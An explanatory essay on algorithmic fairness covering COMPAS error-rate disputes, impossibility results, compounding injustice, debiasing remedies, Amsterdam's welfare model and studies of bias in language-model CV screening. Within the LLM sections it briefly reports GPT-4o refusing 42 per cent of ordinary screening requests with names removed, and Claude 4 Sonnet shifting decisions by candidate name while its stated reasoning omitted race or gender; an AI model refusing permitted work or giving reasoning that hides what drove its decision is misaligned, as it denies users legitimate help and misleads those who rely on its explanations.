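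Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, gives the example of college admissions. If a college believes hardship costs one group 100 points on an entrance test, it will treat a score of 1,500 from that group like 1,600 from another. If it believes the gap reflects free choices, it will compare the raw scores. Either policy can satisfy individual fairness. Neutral-sounding features raise the same problem. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) suggests comparing job applicants by education and experience, but people whom earlier employers unfairly rejected will have less experience.

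Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying their measure of similarity is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Binns describes later attempts to learn a measure from data, or from a panel of ethical experts who compare pairs of people. But data can contain the effects of past unfairness, and the experts still have to make moral judgements. Publishing the measure would at least let applicants see which differences count and argue about them.

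### Individual fairness and individual justice

Binns distinguishes individual fairness from individual justice, the idea that each case should be decided on its own facts, including those no rule anticipated. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, "justice in the particular case". A model that satisfies Dwork's inequality still gives everyone with the same features the same chances, based on what happened to earlier people with those features. Binns therefore regards individual fairness as a kind of generalisation about groups, which may be very small.

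Adding more features to a model does not make it treat people as individuals. Suppose two applicants have identical files, but one earned her rating of 70 while caring for a dying parent. If the model has no feature for this, it has to give them the same score. If the employer adds one, the model will score her by how other carers performed. To treat her as an individual, somebody has to listen to her explanation and decide what it shows about her, which is one reason to let people ask for an exception.

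Individual justice can make treatment less consistent, because two managers might hear the same explanation and reach different decisions. Ofqual faced this conflict in 2020. Teachers knew things about their pupils that no model could capture, but they worked in thousands of schools with no common standard for turning that knowledge into grades.

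## Judging how errors and past injustice fall on groups

A model can give the same score to everyone with the same file and still make its most damaging mistakes mainly about one group. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, argued that COMPAS did this to Black defendants. The debate that followed led researchers to prove that common measures of fairness conflict, and philosophers still disagree about which of them matter.

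### The COMPAS figures

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
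|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those not flagged | 35% | 29% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been flagged. ProPublica called this bias. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as the fourth row shows. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the individual scores were also roughly calibrated by race.

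The two sides were dividing by different numbers. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes it as the share of flagged people who did not reoffend. Calculated that way, it would be 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white ones, reversing the gap.

Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that a data-processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's figures from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error affects how reliable the flags look but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's complaint still holds. More fundamentally, arrests may not measure crime equally well in both groups.

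Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk flag added ten months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve 4.5 extra months on average and white defendants 2.3.

### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe could not have removed the gap in errors just by adjusting the score while keeping its flags equally reliable for both groups. To see why, take two groups of 100 people. In the high-rate group, 50 people have the outcome the model predicts, and in the low-rate group, 25 do. Suppose that in each group the model catches 60 per cent of the true cases, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct.

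In the high-rate group, the model flags 50 people, 30 correctly and 20 wrongly. The group has 50 people without the outcome, so its false positive rate is 40 per cent. In the low-rate group, the model flags 25 people, 15 correctly and 10 wrongly. That group has 75 people without the outcome, so its false positive rate is only 13 per cent. The high-rate group has a higher false positive rate because it gets more flags, both correct and wrong, and has fewer people without the outcome.

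Chouldechova gives the general formula. If p is the base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct and FNR the false negative rate, then:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

With PPV at 0.6 and FNR at 0.4 in each group, the last two terms are the same for both. Only p differs, so the false positive rates must differ too.

Calibration covers people without a flag as well as those with one, so equally reliable flags do not guarantee it. In this example, 40 per cent of the unflagged people in the high-rate group have the outcome, compared with 13 per cent in the low-rate group. A model that gave everyone a score of either 60 or 10 per cent could be calibrated in both groups. To match the base rates, it would have to give the higher score to 80 people in the high-rate group and 30 in the low-rate group. The table compares this model with the first one and with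 one that has equal error rates. Each cell gives the high-rate group first.

| | Equally reliable flags | Calibrated scores | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 and 25 | 80 and 30 | 40 and 30 |
| Flags that are correct | 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% | 75% and 50% |
| True cases among the unflagged | 40% and 13% | 10% and 10% | 33% and 14% |
| False positive rate | 40% and 13% | 64% and 16% | 20% and 20% |
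| False negative rate | 40% and 40% | 4% and 28% | 40% and 40% |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores of any kind. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

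A little algebra shows why. Let a be the average score of people with the outcome and b the average score of people without it. If a group's scores are calibrated, their overall average equals its base rate:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Unless prediction is perfect, this rearranges to:

b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If a and b are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1 and b is 0. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can't all approximately hold unless the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

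### How accuracy limits total unfairness

Since perfect fairness by all these measures is usually out of reach, a developer may want to know how much unfairness is left and where it falls. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that for any yes-or-no outcome:

miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group shares

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between a person's score and the outcome, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The difference in group shares is one group's share of the people with the outcome, minus its share of the people without it. The left side adds up the gaps between the groups, giving more weight to gaps that affect many people from both. The equation assumes that the scores are calibrated for the whole population, though not necessarily within each group.

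In the example, the high-rate group supplies 50 of the 75 people with the outcome and 50 of the 125 without it, so the difference is 0.667 − 0.4, or 0.267. The three models then compare as follows:

| Model | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Error imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable flags | 0.204 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| Calibrated scores | 0.173 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
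| Equal error rates | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.052 |

The model with calibrated scores has the smallest total because it is the most accurate. Changing a model without improving its accuracy can move unfairness between the middle columns but cannot reduce the total. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, those that improved one measure tended to worsen another and raise the total.

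The total is a net figure, so a gap that hurts one group can cancel a gap that hurts the other. It also gives a unit of miscalibration the same weight as a unit of error imbalance, which few people would accept as a moral rule. Elzayn and Goldin say their equation does not settle which mix is ethically best.

The conflict need not arise when the outcome is a matter of degree, such as a job rating. But it does arise in the hiring example, where predictions are calibrated for both groups and yet are 4 points lower for members of B than for equally good members of A.

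### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks most of these measures are not requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he describes a plainly fair prediction method and checks which measures it violates. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and goes to a random room. The method uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

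Suppose room A ends up with 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads. The false positive rate is 30 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B, and the false negative rate is 10 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. Predictions of heads are right 75 per cent of the time in A and 60 per cent in B, so the rooms also differ on the measure Northpointe relied on. These gaps arise even though the base rates are equal, because the coins in B are closer to even and so harder to predict. That is not an injustice to the people in B.

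Hedden considers eleven measures of fairness and rejects all but calibration as requirements. He finds calibration a plausible requirement because, without it, the same score would be evidence of different things for people in different groups.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues. They argue that anyone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a model predicts a defendant's behaviour from what other people did. They accept Hedden's conclusion about coins but deny that it applies to most machine learning, where the other measures might still be necessary.

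A second version of Hedden's example partly answers this reply. He imagines predicting something like loan defaults, then assigning the borrowers to rooms at random. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody has suffered for being in one room rather than the other. However, he assumes that each score equals that borrower's own probability of default, which a model trained on other people's records cannot guarantee. He also acknowledges that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and the information in their files. His argument shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but it leaves open how strongly they suggest it.

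A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be a pure stereotype, as it would be if it gave all 100 members of the high-rate group a score of 50 per cent and all 100 members of the low-rate group 25 per cent. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not enough, and suggests that a fair model may also have to ignore group membership. But these two requirements can conflict. In the hiring example, deleting the group label makes predictions too high on average for B and too low for A. If forced to choose, Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration and let the model use group membership.

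Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Lily Hu, is that everybody belongs to many groups and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all of them. For example, ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. A judge who knew only that the scores were calibrated by race could easily overestimate the risk from a woman with a high score.

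### Weighing false positives against false negatives

Whoever sets a cutoff also decides how many people it is acceptable to detain needlessly to avoid releasing one who will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King think fairness requires caring equally about each group when making this choice. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, or about three to two. For white defendants, it produced 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, or about three to four.

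Hellman also regards such a difference as a warning sign, but not as unfair in itself, because the ratio depends partly on base rates. The model with calibrated scores, for example, applies one cutoff to everybody, yet it makes 16 false positives for every false negative in the high-rate group and fewer than two in the low-rate group. The model with equally reliable flags makes one false positive for every false negative in both groups, even though its false positive rates are 40 and 13 per cent. A court that finds unequal ratios should therefore check whether someone set a harsher cutoff for one group or whether base rates explain the difference.

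The harm done by an error also depends on how the score is used. A false positive can put someone in jail, but if the court used COMPAS to offer help with housing or addiction, a false positive would give someone help they did not need. High bail can also be a heavier burden for people in a poor group. Some philosophers conclude that the groups should have different cutoffs in such cases, but this remedy has its own problems.

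Green and Hu argue that treating the mathematical conflict as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the encyclopedia). The proofs show that certain statistics cannot all be equal across groups, but choosing between these statistics wrongs someone only if that person had a claim to the one the developer gave up. Equal statistics don't guarantee fairness either. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, imagine a judge who denies parole to every prisoner without looking at the facts of any case. This treats all groups alike but wrongs people in each.

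The measures are still useful, but for different purposes. A judge reading a score needs to know whether it is calibrated, because an uncalibrated score will mislead. Someone deciding whether the court should act on the score at all needs the error rates, because they show who will be harmed by its mistakes.

### Reliable people who look unreliable

Error rates can be unequal because good evidence is harder to get for one group than for another. Disadvantaged people, including those who would do well, tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. For example, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts missed loan repayments, so a poor person who would repay has trouble showing it. The philosopher Grant, whose argument the encyclopedia describes, calls this evidentiary unfairness.

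The hiring example has the same problem, even though its predictions are calibrated for each group. If performance and ratings follow bell curves, the employer hires about 61 per cent of the members of A who would perform at 64 or better. It hires about 18 per cent of the equally capable members of B, because they need exceptionally high earlier ratings to make up for their group's average. Because of selective labels, the employer will never see this figure in its own records.

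Lazar and Stone propose a standard that fits such cases. On their view, also reported in the encyclopedia, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. An employer would fail this test if it could cheaply obtain a second rating for applicants from B but didn't. A lender might also fail it by ignoring records of rent payments that would help identify reliable borrowers whom its current features miss.

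### Accurate data about an unjust world

Better evidence helps people whom a model misjudges, but not people whom unjust treatment has made less likely to repay a loan, because the model's unfavourable prediction about them is accurate.

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. Her clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more, adding a financial burden to the violence she has already suffered.

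On Hellman's account, an actor compounds an injustice if the actor takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason to treat the victim in a way that makes the harm worse or more lasting. The insurer's reason is the abuse itself. An employer who turns down Aliyah, a graduate of an unjustly underfunded school, because she lacks skills is acting on an effect of the injustice. Hellman thinks this employer bears some responsibility too, though less than the state that underfunded the school.

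In her third example, employers have discriminated against Darnell because of his race, so he earns less than he should. A lender knows that judging people by income will exclude many Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors. The program selects credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may also have damaged Darnell's credit and health, and men with low pay are less likely to marry. The new predictors may therefore reflect the same injustice as income does.

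Eidelson (2021) discusses a different problem, patterned inequality, in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. Inequality is patterned when it follows lines such as race, so that you can infer a good deal about people's wealth or work from their race. According to the encyclopedia, Eidelson thinks lenders should care whether their models perpetuate this pattern because the pattern itself causes harm.

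The two concerns apply to different people. Suppose unjust schooling caused group B's lower average in the hiring example, but one applicant from B went to an excellent school. Hellman's reason applies to her only weakly, if at all, because she did not suffer that injustice. Rejecting her would still add to the pattern that worries Eidelson. Conversely, the insurer would compound the injustice to Amy even if abuse were equally common in every social group.

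### Whether these reasons bind a lender

Darnell's lender did not discriminate against him, and might say that the employers who did should put things right. Hellman replies that she is not asking the lender to pay compensation. The lender has to decide how to treat him now, and if it refuses him because of the effects of that discrimination, it becomes involved in the injustice.

This is more convincing for Amy than for Darnell, whose lender would refuse anyone with the same finances. Another applicant's income and credit might have suffered because of an illness that was nobody's fault. Hellman is open to the idea that people also have a reason not to compound misfortune. If they do, this applicant's claim may be nearly as strong as Darnell's, and the past injustice adds less to Darnell's claim than it first seemed to.

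Eidelson's concern can apply to an innocent lender without any finding about the past, since it depends on the effects the lender's decisions will have. A small lender has only a weak reason to act on it, because one small lender can barely change the pattern, but a large bank, or a company whose model many banks use, has a much stronger reason.

Hellman also says that the concern about injustice can be outweighed. Her example is someone whose partner is abusive because he was abused himself. Leaving him would add to his harm, but the danger of staying matters more. In hiring and lending, she accepts that her principle may make a difference only for people who fall just short of the usual standard. It would then help an applicant predicted to perform at 62 when the cutoff is 64, but not one predicted to perform at 50.

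Lenders seldom know why a feature predicts default. Hellman thinks they should act on the best evidence, and that their reason to avoid using the feature gets stronger as injustice becomes a more likely cause. Cost also matters, because an insurer that charged abused women the ordinary price could spread the expense over all its customers, but might then lose customers to less scrupulous rivals. She suggests that a law binding every insurer may be necessary, and many American states have passed such laws.

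The hardest question is what a lender owes to someone who would default. Suppose 100 people have low incomes because of discrimination, and 75 of them would repay a loan. The lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, so it refuses them all. For the 75, the refusal clearly makes the earlier injustice worse, because their low pay now also keeps them from buying a home. The other 25 might be worse off with the loan, since they would then have a default as well as low pay. On Hellman's own definition, lending to them could compound the injustice. Their defaults would also deepen the inequality that concerns Eidelson.

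The lender can't tell the 75 applicants who would repay from the 25 who would default, so it has to weigh both possibilities for everyone. When 75 per cent would repay, there is a serious case for lending. If only 40 of the 100 would repay, lending to all of them would put 60 in default, and both reasons would probably count against it. Easier terms can change these figures, as longer loans did in the example of the repealed lending law. A lender that can offer such terms should consider them before deciding that an applicant is too risky.

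## Changing the data or the model

Easier loan terms leave the lender's model unchanged, but other remedies change the model or the data behind it. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, sort these into three kinds: changing the records before training, changing the training, and adjusting the predictions afterwards. Which remedy helps depends on why the model treats the groups differently, and one aimed at the wrong cause can increase errors.

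### Removing the group label

Deleting the group label stops a model from using it directly. In the hiring example, the employer could replace the two group averages with the common average of 55 and keep the weight on the earlier rating at 0.6. Every applicant rated 70 would then get the same prediction:

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 55 = 64

If the recorded gap is real, this is two points too low for members of A and two points too high for members of B.

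A program trained without the label would instead give more weight to the earlier rating or to a proxy such as postcode. Arévalo and Oliva avoid this by training the program with the label. For each applicant, it then makes one prediction as if she belonged to A and another as if she belonged to B, and averages them. For a rating of 70, the predictions are 66 and 62, which again average 64. Postcode gets no weight because it adds no information beyond the label.

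The method does not remove differences in other features. Members of A still have higher earlier ratings on average, so with a cutoff of 64 the employer would hire about 16 per cent of A's applicants and 2 per cent of B's, compared with 25 and 1 per cent under the original model. Arévalo and Oliva tried their method on three standard data sets, including the COMPAS data. It reduced the gap in selection rates by up to 38 per cent, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original models'.

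### Getting better evidence about each person

The model relies on group averages because the earlier rating is unreliable. If the employer raises the rating's reliability from 0.6 to 0.9, the predictions for applicants rated 70 become:

group A: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69

group B: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68

The gap falls from four points to one, and the typical error from 4.9 points to about 2.4. Capable members of B gain most. Among applicants who would perform at 64 or better, the employer now hires 84 per cent of those in A, up from 61, and 63 per cent of those in B, up from 18.

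Collecting the evidence takes work. To reach a reliability of 0.9, the employer would need six independent ratings as good as the first. A well-designed work trial might be as reliable, but some applicants can't take a day off from their current job to attend one.

Collecting more ratings also doesn't remove a bias that all the ratings share. If every manager takes ten points off members of B, the average of six ratings will be as biased as a single rating, and the employer will be more confident in a wrong figure.

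### Correcting or reweighting the records

Suppose blind re-rating has shown that managers took ten points off B's ratings. The employer can add the points back in both jobs and retrain the program. The prediction for an applicant from B with a recorded rating of 70 then rises from 62 to the correct 72. But the employer can do this only if it knows who belongs to B, so deleting group labels from the records can make a bias harder to repair. Johnson is similarly open to programs that refer to race explicitly in order to counterbalance the effect of proxies.

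If the gap was real, the same correction overrates the applicant by ten points. The correction that Abbasi and colleagues propose has the same risk.

Reweighting leaves each record unchanged but alters how much it counts in training. Suppose a city's investigators judged 60 of 100 foreign applicants for welfare to be worth investigating, and 40 of 100 local ones. One simple scheme uses these weights:

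| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign applicants | 60 cases, each counting as 0.83 | 40 cases, each counting as 1.25 |
| Local applicants | 40 cases, each counting as 1.25 | 60 cases, each counting as 0.83 |

Each cell now counts as 50 cases, so being foreign no longer predicts the label. This repair makes sense if the investigators were prejudiced or the sample was lopsided. But if the two groups really did differ, the program learns the wrong rates for both.

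Developers can also add cases that go against the stereotype. Johnson imagines a program that learns from past candidates to judge who looks "presidential", using skin tone and how femininely a person dresses. It would reject anyone in feminine dress. With enough successful women in the records, dress would stop being a useful guide. But Johnson points out that such cases are scarce because of the same bias they are meant to correct. A developer could invent some, but the program would then learn from outcomes that never happened.

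### Fairness constraints

A developer can also leave the records alone and change what the program tries to achieve. Instead of minimising error only, the program minimises error plus a penalty for treating the groups differently:

average squared error + λ × (gap between the groups)²

Here the gap is the difference between the predictions for members of A and B with the same rating, and λ sets how much weight it gets. If the recorded gap is real and λ is 0.25, the best compromise for applicants rated 70 is 65 for A and 63 for B. That halves the gap and raises the typical error only from 4.9 to 5.0 points. As λ grows, both predictions approach 64 and the error approaches 5.3.

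Mathematics can't determine the value of λ, because it expresses how much accuracy the employer is willing to give up. It can't determine which penalty to use either. A developer who penalises unequal false positive rates instead will get a different model, which may do worse on the first measure.

The table compares the remedies discussed so far for applicants with a recorded rating of 70. The last two columns give the prediction error for the applicant from B, depending on where the recorded gap came from.

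| Remedy | A's prediction | B's prediction | Error for B, real gap | Error for B, biased managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 62 | 0 | −10 |
| Common average | 64 | 64 | +2 | −8 |
| More reliable ratings | 69 | 68 | 0 | −10 |
| Ten points added to B's ratings | 66 | 72 | +10 | 0 |
| Constraint with λ at 0.25 | 65 | 63 | +1 | −9 |

No remedy is right both when the gap is real and when it comes from bias, and the employer's file looks the same either way. The common average and the constraint are compromises that limit the damage if the gap is real, but they correct little of a ten-point bias.

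### Separate cutoffs

The last opportunity comes after the model has made its predictions. With a single cutoff of 64, the employer hires about 13 per cent of all applicants, nearly all of them from A. To hire 13 per cent of each group, it would need a cutoff of 66.7 for A and 56.7 for B.

If the managers are biased, these cutoffs are right, because a member of B who is predicted to score 56.7 will actually perform at 66.7. If the gap is real, the last people hired from B will perform ten points below the last people hired from A.

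The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This may also rule out adding ten points to one group's scores to cancel a proven bias. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex, which rules out separate cutoffs. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified rival, but not as a standing policy. An employer can avoid these restrictions by improving the evidence it collects about everybody instead.

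### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried reweighting on real welfare applicants. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out applications that deserved investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

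The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Lighthouse Reports analysed the model and had the city run tests on its own data. It notes that the label was open to subjective interpretation, which the city admitted.

Officials chose to compare groups by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. For the first model, this was 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. Comparing the share of flags that were wrong would have reversed the result, since that share was 40 per cent for Dutch applicants and 33 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

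The city then reweighted the records by nationality, much as in the table of foreign and local applicants. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to those of applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those of applicants with a Western one. It did the reverse for the other cases.

| Process | Groups it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
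| First model | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), and people with non-Western nationalities (almost twice as often) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

After the tests, the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register described the model as treating groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the 2023 pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 live applications, and an employee checked each flag before any investigation. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model flagged more people than caseworkers had while being hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

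Lighthouse Reports suggests that the extra flags probably came from a cutoff that was too low. More than half the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Raising the cutoff would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, and with so few applications in each group, chance may have played a part.

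The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap as a side effect. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women worse off.

The project team wanted another year of testing, but could not rule out that the model discriminated. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased too.

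### Instructions to a language model

An employer that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, so the easiest remedy is to tell it in the prompt to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. They gave models real CVs under different names and asked whether to interview each candidate.

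With a bare prompt, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Under the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Given Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

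Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Such instructions remain unreliable in newer models. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one out of 10 under twelve male and twelve female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced the gap by an estimated 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B showed a significant preference only after the researchers added the instruction.

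Removing the names eliminated almost all of the gap. The CVs were otherwise identical, so this was bound to happen, and it doesn't show that deleting names is enough for real CVs, which also mention colleges and hobbies. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42 per cent of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

Instructions to avoid stereotypes can also overcorrect. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), with prompts designed to counter stereotypes, accuracy was 95 per cent on test sentences that went against a stereotype but only 80 per cent on sentences that fitted one. A milder version raised both figures to about 96 per cent.

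### Further training

A developer can train a language model further to weaken its stereotypes. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) did this with questions about money that used gendered terms. The training also reduced gender bias on two other benchmarks, which included names and pronouns not used in the training, and it worked better than prompting models to correct themselves. This suggests that such training can carry over to new wording, though good benchmark scores don't guarantee fair decisions.

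Further training can undo the benefit. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. It treated groups alike but was not very helpful. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the language model learns to produce answers that a second program, the reward model, scores more highly. The answers improved, but the model became more sensitive to race and gender, partly because the reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person.

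To counter this, Demir and colleagues trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. In their most successful version, the program rewrites the answers to the "male" prompt to refer to a woman and scores them alongside the answers to the "female" prompt. It does the same in the other direction, and penalises any difference in the average scores. Because both sets of answers are scored against the same prompt, the reward model's tendency to score one prompt higher cancels out.

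This kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of bias, but none of the four methods tested prevented that growth. One method, which made the model's word choices similar for both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but led the model to insert remarks about race or gender into longer answers. An employer that wants written assessments should therefore test the model on that task.

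Commercial developers seldom publish enough about their training to show which step changed a model's behaviour, though the changes can be large. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models first favoured white names, then favoured Black names by 0.61 points in GPT-4o mini, and later showed no significant preference.

### Editing a model's internal representations

A more direct approach is to remove information about the group from inside the model. Researchers first tried this on older software that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. They found a direction in those numbers that separated "he" from "she" and removed it from words such as "nurse". In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this hid the words' association with gender without erasing it. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist"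 and other words that people associate with women. A program could still use such patterns to work out which gender a word had leaned towards.

Researchers now check for such traces. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), for example, trains one new classifier to recover the protected attribute after erasure and another to test whether the representations are still useful for their original task.

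Karvonen and Marks edited language models while the models were reading CVs. At each layer of its calculation, a language model holds a list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over texts about white people and over texts about Black people, and used the difference between the averages to define a race direction. They then moved every new CV to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

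new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

If one group's texts had an average position of 3 and the other's had 1, every CV would move to 2, halfway between them, as with the prediction of 64 in the hiring example. They did the same for gender.

In four open models, this reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every realistic setting, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using more explicit signals. However, it lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

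The evidence for this method is better than for any of the instructions, but an employer can use it only with access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. The experiment covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and the prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. The experiment also did not test whether the edited models chose the better candidates.

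That omission matters because a model that picked at random would show no group gap. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether models choose the better candidate, using pairs of CVs in which one candidate has all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96 per cent of pairs, but many other models did worse. When two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one instead of reporting a tie. An employer could run both tests before and after a remedy to see whether it has made the model fairer or just worse at judging candidates.

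### Whether a technical remedy can be enough

Johnson argues that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution, mainly because discarding useful features that are also proxies, such as a philosopher's publication record, reduces accuracy. She adds that choosing another measure of success, such as contributions to diversity, would bring in its own moral and political assumptions.

Making a model fairer does not always make it less accurate. In the hiring example, more reliable ratings reduced both the gap and the errors, and the edits by Karvonen and Marks removed most of a preference with little loss of accuracy in two of their four models. When a language model prefers one of two CVs that differ only in the name, removing that preference loses no accuracy.

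Her conclusion still holds for the choice of remedy. The employer can't tell from its records whether adding ten points to group B's ratings would correct an injustice or create an error, so somebody has to look for other evidence, such as blind re-rating. Even if the gap proves to be real, evidence alone won't settle what to do. A program can calculate that equal predictions would raise the typical error from 4.9 to 5.3 points, but the employer has to decide whether to accept the larger error, and the applicants and colleagues affected by it may disagree.

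## Limiting what a prediction may decide

An employer that can't decide how to change its model can keep the model as it is and limit what it uses the predictions to decide. Sometimes the law requires such a limit, even when the generalisation behind the prediction is true.

### Pensions and insurance priced by sex

In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power took almost 15 per cent more from women's pay than from men's towards the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled against the department. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, protects individuals, and that "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify treating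 a woman worse if it doesn't apply to her. Many women die younger than the average man, and because nobody could tell in advance which women would, the ruling protected all of them.

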